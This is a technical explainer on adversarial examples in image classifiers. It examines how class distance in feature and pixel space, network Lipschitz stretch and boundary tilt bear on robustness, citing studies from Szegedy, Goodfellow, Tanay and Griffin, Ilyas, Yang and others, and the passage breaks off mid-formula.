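# Why classes that lie close together in a learned feature space are more exposed to adversarial perturbations

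## What it means for two classes to be close

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations called layers. Training adjusts the layers' settings until the network labels a large set of example images correctly. A trained network can label new images with high accuracy and still mislabel an image that someone has deliberately made a very small change to. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed image is called an adversarial example.

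Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a barely visible perturbation that made the network misclassify the image. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) and is reproduced in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that GoogLeNet correctly labelled "panda" and raised or lowered its pixel values by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon".

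The distance between two classes in a network's internal representation does not determine how much an attacker has to change an image to move it from one class to the other. One intuitive explanation of adversarial errors is that some classes lie close together inside the network, so a small change moves an image from one to the other, but this treats the two distances as the same. Some designers of defences go further and treat closeness as the main cause of adversarial examples.

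### From image to prediction

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The layers of the network turn this list into another list of numbers, the features. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) follow the standard practice of dividing a classifier into a feature extractor, which is everything up to the features, and a linear last layer. For each class, the last layer multiplies each feature by that class's weight for it, adds up the products and adds a constant specific to the class. The result is the class's score, or logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

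An image's features are its coordinates, so each image is a point in a feature space that often has hundreds of dimensions. The class mean of "cat" is the average of the feature vectors of all the cat images. The inter-class distance between cats and dogs in feature space is the distance between their class means. We could also average the raw images and measure the distance between those averages in pixels, which is a different quantity. The within-class spread of "cat" is the amount that individual cat images scatter around the cat mean.

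For a single image, the relevant distance is the one to the decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes. The feature margin is the distance from the image's feature vector to the nearest boundary in feature space. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction. Attackers can only change the image, so their success depends on the input margin, which is harder to compute than the feature margin. As Ngnawé and colleagues note, finding the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks, and a successful attack shows only that the margin is no larger than the change the attacker used.

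### The feature margin

With a linear last layer, the feature margin takes only a little geometry. Take an image that the network assigns to class A, with feature vector z, and ask how far z would have to move to reach the boundary with class B. Write u and v for the weight vectors of A and B, and a and b for their constants. The two logits are u·z + a and v·z + b, where the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". The gap between them is

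gap = (u − v)·z + (a − b)

and the boundary is the set of points where this gap is zero. If z moves by a step s, the gap changes by (u − v)·s. Among steps of a given length, the one that shrinks the gap fastest runs directly against u − v, and it shrinks the gap by the length of the step times the length of u − v. So the shortest step that closes the gap has length

feature margin = (logit of A − logit of B) / ‖u − v‖

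where the double bars stand for length. With more than two classes, the feature margin is the smallest such value over all of A's rivals.

Suppose there are only two features, with u = (3, 0), v = (0, 4) and no constants. An image with features (3, 1) gets logits of 9 and 4, a gap of 5. The difference u − v is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the feature margin is 5/5 = 1. Moving the features a distance of 1 in the opposite direction to u − v gives (2.4, 1.8), where both logits equal 7.2.

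The class with the second-highest logit is not always the nearest neighbour, because the distance also depends on the denominator. Suppose a third class C has a logit of only 3 and its weight vector is at distance 12 from u. The gap to C is 6, larger than the gap to B, but the boundary with C is only 6/12 = 0.5 away. A small difference between two weight vectors also does not by itself bring the boundary closer. If u − v and a − b both shrink to a tenth of their size, so does the logit gap, and the feature margin stays the same.

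The nearest-mean rule, which assigns each point to the class whose mean is closest, uses class means most directly. The boundary between two classes then lies halfway between their means. If the means are 10 apart, the boundary is 5 from each, so an example that sits 2 from its own mean in the direction of the other has a feature margin of 3. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) studies a related rule that replaces the means with learned reference points called prototypes.

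The general formula gives the same answer, because a nearest-mean rule is a linear last layer whose weight vectors are the class means. The logit gap is half the difference between the squared distances to the two means, here (64 − 4)/2 = 30. Dividing this by 10, the distance between the weight vectors, gives 3.

Examples have smaller feature margins when their classes are closer together. Suppose two class means are 10 apart, with the decision boundary halfway between them. An example that sits 2 from its own mean, in the direction of the other mean, has a feature margin of 3. If the means were 6 apart, its margin would be 1. Spread within a class also affects the margin, but only along the line that joins the two means. With the means 10 apart, an example that sits 2 from its mean at right angles to that line still has a margin of 5.

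### What an attacker can reach

None of this says how much an attacker has to change the image. A change in pixels passes through every layer before it becomes a change in features, and it can grow on the way. The stretch of the network is the largest factor by which it enlarges a distance between two inputs when it maps them to features. Mathematicians call this the Lipschitz constant. If h(x) stands for the features of an image x, the stretch L is the smallest number for which

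‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of images x and x′.

The link between the two margins now takes three steps. Suppose a perturbation changes the prediction for an image with feature margin m. Then it has carried the feature vector to the boundary or beyond, so the features have moved by at least m. But they cannot have moved by more than L times the size of the perturbation. The perturbation must therefore be at least m/L in size:

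input margin ≥ feature margin / stretch

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) states this inequality for networks with a linear last layer. Khan and colleagues prove a more general version that allows any classifier on top of the features and requires the bound on the stretch to hold only near the image in question.

Here is what the inequality gives for the nearest-mean example, with the example always 2 from its own mean.

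| Distance between class means, in features | Feature margin | Stretch | Guaranteed input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 3 | 300 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 8 | 300 | 0.027 |

Raising the stretch from 5 to 300 cuts the guarantee by a factor of sixty. Doubling the distance between the means recovers very little of that loss. The means would have to lie 364 apart to restore the guarantee of 0.6 at a stretch of 300.

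A stretch in the hundreds is plausible. When one layer feeds into another, the stretch of the pair can be as large as the product of their individual stretches, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the stretch of each of the eight main layers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier of 2012, and got values between 2.75 and 11. The product of the bounds for the seven layers before the last is about 198,000, leaving aside the network's normalization steps.

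Goodfellow and colleagues explained how even one layer can amplify a tiny change. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1. If an attacker shifts each input by 0.007, less than one per cent of its range, in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum increases by 0.007 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 2.2.

### Why feature distance needs a yardstick

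Suppose an engineer multiplies every feature of a trained network by ten and divides the weights of the last layer by ten. The logits and predictions don't change, so the network has exactly the same adversarial examples. But class means that were 10 apart are now 100 apart, and a feature margin of 3 is now 30. The stretch also grows tenfold, from 300 to 3,000, so the ratio in the inequality is still 30/3,000 = 0.01.

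So comparing how far apart two networks hold their classes in feature space means little unless we also know how much each network stretches distances. Training can also make perturbations relatively smaller just by scaling up the features. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed networks' internal activations during training, hoping to make the networks more resistant. When the activations had no upper limit, they grew so large that the added perturbations were negligible by comparison.

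Comparing the distances between two pairs of classes is more reliable within one network than across networks, because the same scale applies to both pairs. But the network may still stretch distances more in some regions and directions than in others.

### A floor under the input margin

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the input margin. The actual margin may be larger, because the stretch describes the worst case over all images and directions, and the network may stretch much less in the direction from a particular image to its nearest boundary.

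In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how wide the gap can be. For a small network with ordinary training, the inequality guaranteed a median input margin of 0.012, while the median perturbation found by an attack was 0.97, about eighty times larger. Most of the discrepancy came from their estimate of the stretch, which was about forty times larger than the steepest slope they could find in the network. The remaining factor of about two came from the difference between the steepest slope and the slope along the attack's path.

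The stretch is hard to estimate. Khan and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no efficient general method is known. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the numerical bounds for standard pretrained networks as vacuous, meaning they are so large that the guarantee covers almost nothing. The bounds for networks built to limit their stretch are not vacuous.

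A small feature margin lowers the guaranteed minimum for the input margin, but the true input margin can be far above that minimum, so close classes are not necessarily more exposed. Szegedy and colleagues made a similar point in 2013 when they noted that a large upper bound on how much a network stretches distances does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough bound rules them out. For close classes to be more exposed, the network has to stretch distances by roughly similar amounts for close and distant pairs of classes. Geometry alone does not settle whether trained networks do this, so researchers have to test it by attacking them.

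### Attacks, budgets and training methods

An experiment first needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, so an attacker with an L∞ budget may alter the whole image as long as no number changes by more than ε.

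Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses the usual budgets for this dataset, 8/255 in L∞ (about 0.031) and 0.5 in L2. The L∞ budget allows larger changes in L2 terms, since moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7. A guaranteed L2 margin of 0.6, as in the first row of the table above, would therefore cover the L2 budget but not the L∞ budget, because moving every number by only about 3/255 already gives an L2 length of 0.6.

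The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test.

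PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, including the same scaling problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with logits so large that the gradients PGD relies on rounded to zero almost everywhere. The attack failed, which made the network look robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant let the attack work without changing any of the network's decisions.

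AutoAttack combines two improved versions of PGD with an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification and another that uses no gradients. On over 50 published models, it nearly always found less robustness than the original papers had reported, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. It is still the usual test of robustness in 2026.

Any of these attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attacker pushes the image away from the correct class and accepts any wrong one. A targeted attacker picks the wrong class in advance and pushes the image towards it, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they made AlexNet label several unrelated images "ostrich". The choice matters when studying how close two classes are, because only a targeted attack measures how hard it is to reach a particular class.

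The usual summary of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This figure can overstate robustness, because a better attack might cause more errors. Networks trained in the standard way, on unmodified images only, generally have very low robust accuracy. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a large face recognition network's accuracy falls from 95.8% to zero under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

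Adversarial training is the main alternative. Each training step attacks the current network and then adjusts it to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as an inner problem, finding the perturbation that does the most damage, and an outer problem, choosing the network parameters that keep this damage small. Their best CIFAR-10 network of 2017 reached 46% robust accuracy against PGD at the 8/255 budget. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% against the stronger AutoAttack at the same budget, with 93.6% accuracy on unmodified images.

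## Two classes and a straight boundary

The input margin of a deep network is hard to find, and a failed attack can make it look larger than it is. A linear classifier avoids this problem. It compares one weighted sum of the pixel values with a threshold, with no layers in between to stretch distances, so its boundary is flat and an image's input margin is its distance from that boundary. If the two classes also have a simple enough shape, we can calculate the exact error rate under attack.

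### Two round classes

Suppose each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, so that in every direction its examples scatter around the class mean with standard deviation s, the within-class spread. The two means lie 2m apart, and the classes are equally common. The boundary is perpendicular to the line between the means and crosses it at the midpoint. No other boundary makes fewer errors on these classes.

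Only an example's position along the line between the means affects its prediction. The classifier gets an example wrong if it lies more than m from its own mean in the direction of the other one. The share of examples that do so is

clean error = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can push every example a distance ε towards the boundary, which has the same effect as moving both means that much closer to it:

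error under attack = Φ(−(m − ε)/s)

Here are three settings with a budget of 1.

| Distance between means (2m) | m | Spread (s) | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 15.9% |

Halving the distance between the means in the first row raises the clean error to 6.7%, and so does doubling the spread, because clean error depends only on the ratio m/s. But the attack adds about 24 percentage points of error when the distance is halved and only about 9 when the spread is doubled. The last row is the middle row at twice the scale with the attacker's budget unchanged, so the budget covers a whole standard deviation in the middle row and only half of one in the last. Two pairs of classes that are equally easy to tell apart can therefore differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

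This matters for any measure that divides distance by spread. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) gives the expected distance from an example to its nearest adversarial counterpart as a function of the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance between the means in units of the spread. This works only if the perturbation is also measured in units of the spread. The last two settings in the table both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, but the average example lies 1.56 from the boundary in one and 3.12 in the other. Unequal spreads also make one class more exposed than the other.

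### A ceiling set by the class means

Real classes are not round clouds. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the distance between the means limits the robustness of an accurate linear classifier whatever shape the classes have. They defined a classifier's robustness as the average, over all the data, of the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. For two equally common classes and a boundary through the origin, their theorem states that

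average robustness ≤ ½ · (distance between class means) + 2M · R

where R is the error rate and M is the largest length that any image has. If the boundary does not pass through the origin, the last term doubles to 4M · R, and classes of unequal size add a further term.

The proof is short when the classifier makes no errors. The classifier predicts the first class when w·x + b is positive and the second when it is negative. Dividing w·x + b by the length of w gives the signed distance of x from the boundary. The average distance is therefore half the first class's average signed distance minus half the second's. Because the formula is linear, its average over a class equals its value at the class mean. The subtraction cancels b and leaves half the gap between the means along the direction of w. That gap cannot exceed the full distance between the means, so the average robustness is at most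 half that distance.

Classification errors loosen the limit because a misclassified example enters this calculation with the wrong sign, and correcting the sign adds twice its distance from the boundary. No image lies more than M from a boundary through the origin, so errors raise the limit by at most 2M times the error rate.

Every accurate linear classifier is therefore easy to attack when the class means are close together, regardless of how it is trained. The same argument applies to the last layer of a deep network, with features in place of pixels. If two classes are equally common and the network separates them without error, the average distance from an example's features to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class means in feature space. The size of the pixel change needed to cross the boundary still depends on how much the network stretches pixel changes when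 it maps them to features.

### Vertical and horizontal lines

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated the ceiling with artificial images of d pixels, √d on each side. Each image in the first class has one bright vertical line, and every pixel is brighter by a small amount a. Each image in the second class has one bright horizontal line, and every pixel is darker by a.

A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier cannot. Without the shift in brightness, both classes have the same average image, a uniform grey, so no linear classifier can separate them. With the shift, a linear classifier can add up all the pixels, divide by √d and subtract 1. The result is √d · a for every vertical image and −√d · a for every horizontal one, so this classifier makes no errors. Its weight vector has length 1, so every image lies exactly √d · a from the boundary. This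 is half the distance between the class means, which is the upper limit on the robustness of any error-free linear classifier.

With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes the prediction. Replacing a vertical line with a horizontal one takes a change of length about 2.8. We can bring the robustness as close to zero as we like by reducing a, and the classifier still makes no errors.

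A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pixels together in pairs before weighting and adding them, can detect the direction of the line. For two-by-two-pixel images, the one Fawzi and colleagues chose takes the difference between two diagonally opposite pixels and multiplies it by the difference between the other two. The product is 1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal. They differ by 1, so the smallest perturbation moves each by a half and has length 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a = 0.05, the linear classifier's robustness on the same images is 0.1.

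### Why quadratic classifiers have a looser cap

The ceiling for quadratic classifiers depends not on the class means but on a table for each class that lists the average product of each pair of pixels. The table records which pixels tend to be bright together, so two classes with identical means can have very different tables. For a classifier that makes no errors, the ceiling is 2√(K · D), where D measures the difference between the two tables and K, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the classifier can treat the two classes. When D is small, the square root raises the ceiling further, since the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

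Fawzi and colleagues calculated both ceilings for two real tasks and trained support vector machines (SVMs), a standard type of classifier with linear and non-linear versions. The tasks were to tell fours from fives in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, and to tell airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1.

| | MNIST, 4 against 5 | CIFAR-10, airplane against car |
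|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for error-free linear classifiers | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Robustness of the linear SVM | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Ceiling for error-free quadratic classifiers (K = 1) | 1.4 | 0.87 |
| Robustness of the quadratic SVM | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The linear results fit the theory, since the pair with the closer means has the less robust classifier. But two pairs are little evidence, and the theorem does not explain why the linear SVM's robustness on CIFAR-10 was as low as 0.04. The SVM misclassified 14.5% of its training images there, so the error term alone is at least 0.29, and the theorem allows a robustness of up to 0.35.

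The quadratic ceilings exclude very little. A ceiling of 1.4, for example, is almost as large as 1.41, the greatest possible distance between two images of length 1 with no negative pixels. On the digits, the quadratic SVM was more than twice as robust as the linear one. On the photographs it was slightly less robust, although it made fewer errors on test images (15.3% against 21.3%).

Fawzi and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples arise when a classifier is too inflexible for its task. The results on photographs do not support this well. They suggested that better training might bring quadratic classifiers closer to their ceiling. They also tested VGG-16 and VGG-19, two deep networks of the time that are far more flexible than any SVM, and found that a perturbation with 0.3% of the image's norm was enough, on average, to change the prediction.

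### Distant means and a tilted boundary

Close means rule out a robust linear classifier, but distant means do not ensure one. The proof above used the gap between the means as measured along w, and this equals the full distance only if w points along the line that joins them. If w makes an angle θ with that line and the boundary still passes through the midpoint, each mean lies only

m · cos θ

from the boundary. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derived the same expression for the average distance of all examples, counting misclassified ones as negative. Take two means 10 apart. An upright boundary, at right angles to the line between them, is 5 from each. If the boundary tilts until the cosine is 0.1, which is an angle of about 84 degrees, the distance falls to 0.5.

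Image data vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and tilting the boundary towards a direction with little variation has almost no effect on accuracy. If the classes were round, with equal variation in every direction, a tilt like this would ruin the classifier's accuracy, and training would avoid it.

Tilting the boundary can greatly raise the error under attack while barely changing the clean error. In the first setting in the table of round classes, m = 3 and the spread is 1. Suppose the classes keep these values along the line between the means but also have a thin direction, in which the means coincide and the spread is only 0.01. If the boundary tilts towards the thin direction until the cosine of the angle between its normal and the line between the means is 0.1, the means are 0.3 from the boundary instead of 3, and the spread at right angles to the boundary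 shrinks from 1 to about 0.1. The clean error rises only from 0.13% to 0.14%, but with a budget of 1, the error under attack rises from 2.3% to practically 100%.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, made this the basis of a general explanation. Images occupy a thin sheet within the space of possible pixel values. A class boundary extends beyond this sheet and can lie very close to it while still separating the classes well. In their example, the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in another, and tilting a boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data points. They showed that whenever the data contain directions of low variance, every linear classifier has a similar counterpart that performs almost as well but is arbitrarily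 vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

Random noise would not reveal such a boundary either. A random perturbation spreads its length over all d directions, so only about 1/√d of that length is directed toward the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues proved that linear classifiers tolerate larger random perturbations than adversarial ones, by a factor that grows as √d. Their linear SVM for digits withstood random perturbations of length 0.97, compared with 0.08 for adversarial ones.

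Tanay and Griffin proposed their account as an alternative to that of Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that many tiny changes add up to a large one because images have so many pixels. They objected that the weighted sum itself also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged MNIST images from 28 to 200 pixels a side, a linear SVM kept the same error rate, and the perturbations that fooled it were no harder to see.

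### When training tilts the boundary

Tanay and Griffin attributed adversarial vulnerability to overfitting, which happens when training fits accidental details of the training examples. They built two classes of 100 by 100 pixel images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images used only the right half, and the only way to fool it was to change that half from black to white or from white to black.

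They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept their labels. The noise images could only be classified by guessing, so the lowest possible error rate was 2.5%. An SVM that tolerated some training errors had a boundary about 3 degrees from upright. When they forced the SVM to fit every training image, including the noise, the boundary tilted by about 87 degrees. At that angle, the class means are about a twentieth as far from the boundary as they could be. The perturbations that fooled this classifier were barely visible and looked like static, much like those that fool deep networks.

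The same thing happened when Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on real digits to separate threes from sevens. They varied the strength of L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the weight vector. The boundary was about 4 degrees from upright with the strongest penalty and about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. As the penalty weakened beyond that point, training error approached zero, test error rose and the weights shifted towards directions of low variance.

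"A New Angle on L2 Regularization" (2018) explains how the penalty on the length of w controls the boundary's angle. The training objective scores an example by w·x + b, which is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of w. A strong penalty keeps w short and the scores small, and in that range every example counts in proportion to its distance. Training then maximises the average distance, which makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between the class means. Under a weak penalty w grows long, examples on the correct side soon stop counting, and training tilts the boundary to accommodate the misclassified ones.

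This remedy works only if the penalty applies to distances in pixels. Tanay and Griffin also trained an SVM on digits after whitening, a standard preprocessing step that rescales the data to have the same spread in every direction. The classifier worked well, with a test error of 1.5%. Measured in pixels, however, its boundary was at an angle of almost 90 degrees, and perturbations of the order of 10⁻¹⁸ changed its predictions. Whitening, a single linear step before the classifier, had caused the stretch by enormously magnifying the directions in which the data varied least, some of which contained only rounding errors.

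Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks overfit in a similar, non-linear way, but their evidence was thin. In 2018 they trained LeNet, a small network, on MNIST, once with a weak penalty and once with a strong one. The strong penalty lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%, and fooling the network took larger perturbations. However, they found that the penalty helped less as models became more non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a related penalty on another MNIST network. At one strength, the network's training error stayed above 5%, and weaker penalties brought no benefit.

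### Tilt without overfitting

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested the overfitting explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by at most 0.5 in L2 so that a standard network would assign it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

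The second network reached 63.3% accuracy when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when all images of a class received the same wrong label (all cats became "deer", for example). If the perturbations had only exploited noise that the first network had fitted, the second should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%. When the wrong labels were fixed for each class, anything a person could recognise in the images pointed to the wrong answer, so the useful information must have come from the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice but that help classify new images. They allowed that there may be other causes, and cited adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran that contain no such patterns.

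Their result is strong evidence against overfitting as the general cause, but it doesn't rule out tilt itself. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with the same uneven spread, for which the most accurate boundary is usually tilted. This boundary weights each direction by the gap between the means divided by the square of the spread, so a direction with little spread and a small but reliable gap gets a large weight.

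Suppose the means of the two classes are 6 apart in one direction, with a spread of 2, and 0.2 apart in another, with a spread of 0.05. A boundary perpendicular to the first direction is 3 from each mean and has an error rate of 6.7%. The most accurate boundary relies heavily on the second direction and has an error rate of 0.6%, but it is only 0.16 from each mean. An attacker who can move each point by up to 0.2 raises the error rate of the perpendicular boundary to about 8% and that of the more accurate one to about 76%. In this model, adversarial training turns the boundary back towards the perpendicular one, at some loss of accuracy on unperturbed points.

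Tanay and Griffin had allowed for this in 2016. They distinguished tilt that improves accuracy from tilt that only fits noise, and noted that the useful kind could be large on some problems. They guessed that the tilt in deep networks is the kind that only fits noise, but the relabelling experiment suggests that much of it is useful.

Training can also leave a tilt unrelated to the data. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies small networks whose training images all lie in a flat subspace of the pixel space. Each training step changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training images, so the part of the vector that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value. That part doesn't affect the network's output on training images, but it does affect the output on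 an image that an attacker has pushed out of the subspace.

Melamed and colleagues proved that one fixed direction, added or subtracted, can change the prediction for any image in the subspace if enough of the network's units respond to it. The perturbation is short compared with a typical image. The proof needs many more unused directions than the network has units, and it covers only two-layer networks. Smaller initial random weights reduce the problem, as does L2 regularisation, which shrinks the unused weights at every step. Real images lie only roughly in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions contain 90% of the variance, and the rest contain the other 10%.

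*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) describes a curved version of the same idea. Early in training the boundary moves very close to the sheet of images, and later it forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Such accounts cannot cover every case, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the sheet itself in 2019, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out.

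In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed a deep network's prediction. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones. A linear classifier with ten classes has at most nine boundaries around any one class, so the search would find at most nine perturbations. In the deep networks it was still finding them after 50 steps, and in a network with standard training even the fiftieth was hard to see.

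So the boundary lies close to the images, as Tanay and Griffin proposed, but it is not a single tilted plane. Paiton and colleagues left the connection with overfitting for later work. They found that adversarial training moves the boundary away from the images and flattens it, and that the training method affects the distance much more than the architecture or the test accuracy does. The pixel distances between the ten classes were the same for all of these networks, so they cannot explain why the boundary was closer in some than in others.

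## Distances between classes in pixel space

Pixel distances cannot explain differences between networks trained on the same images, but they could limit the robustness of every network. If a cat photograph and a dog photograph were no more than twice the maximum perturbation size apart, an attacker could change both into the image halfway between them, and any classifier would get at least one of the two wrong.

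### The nearest image of another class

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this happens in four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs grouped into nine broad classes). For each image, they measured the L∞ distance in pixel space to the nearest training image with a different label, rather than the distance between class means.

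| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget. This holds for MNIST even at a budget of 0.3, which many other experiments use. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 pixel values.

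Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of images from these figures. One SVHN image appears twice, once labelled 1 and once labelled 5, and three Restricted ImageNet photographs appear both as cats and as dogs. In some other datasets, the classes are closer together. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, found a smallest distance of 0.067 in CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. This only just exceeds twice the 8/255 budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives 0.07 for a set of traffic signs. It also gives an L2 distance of 3.61 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about seven times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

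### From separation to a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that when classes are separated, there is always a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose that images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each point to the class containing the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, the altered image is still within r of the original cat but more than r from every dog, because every dog was at least 2r from the original. The classifier therefore still predicts "cat". For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

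Ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. When Yang and colleagues also trained networks on the CIFAR-10 test images, robust accuracy on those images reached 99.99%. Their best network trained without the test images got 52% under a ten-step PGD attack. The gap has since narrowed, with the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reaching about 75% under a stronger attack.

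The theorem does not help find the classifier, because the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With only a training set, the rule gives each image the label of the nearest training image. Park and colleagues found that, in L∞, this mislabels about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images. Two images of the same class can differ by the full range of 1.0 in some pixel, so the nearest training image often belongs to another class. This result mainly shows that raw pixel distance is a poor guide to what an image depicts. It does not establish Park and colleagues' conclusion that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the pixel space, because other classifiers might still succeed.

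In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels at random and measured the distances again. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which they took as evidence that the separation is a property of the real classes. But 0.125 is still about four times the usual 8/255 budget, and the theorem requires only twice the budget. A robust classifier therefore exists for the shuffled training images too, even though their labels have no pattern to learn. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled image also barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Much of the separation seems to come from how sparsely 50,000 images fill 3,072 dimensions.

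Learning can then fail for several reasons. One is too little data. Before Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, their network with the highest robust accuracy reached 91% on its training images and 49% on test images. Computation may be another reason. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems where a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find it. An engineer also can't determine from the measured separation how large the perturbations in training should be. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), accuracy on CIFAR-10 was best when the perturbations were less than a fifth of the size implied by the separation.

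### Changing the images and keeping the labels

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in many ways besides the distances between their classes, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of distance. Ding, Lui and colleagues instead altered the images within each dataset while keeping their content recognisable (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019).

They made MNIST digits "binary" by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. To smooth the digits, they computed the average brightness around each pixel and kept this average wherever it was higher than the pixel's own value, which gives the strokes grey edges. For CIFAR-10 they changed the saturation, replacing each value x by

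½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

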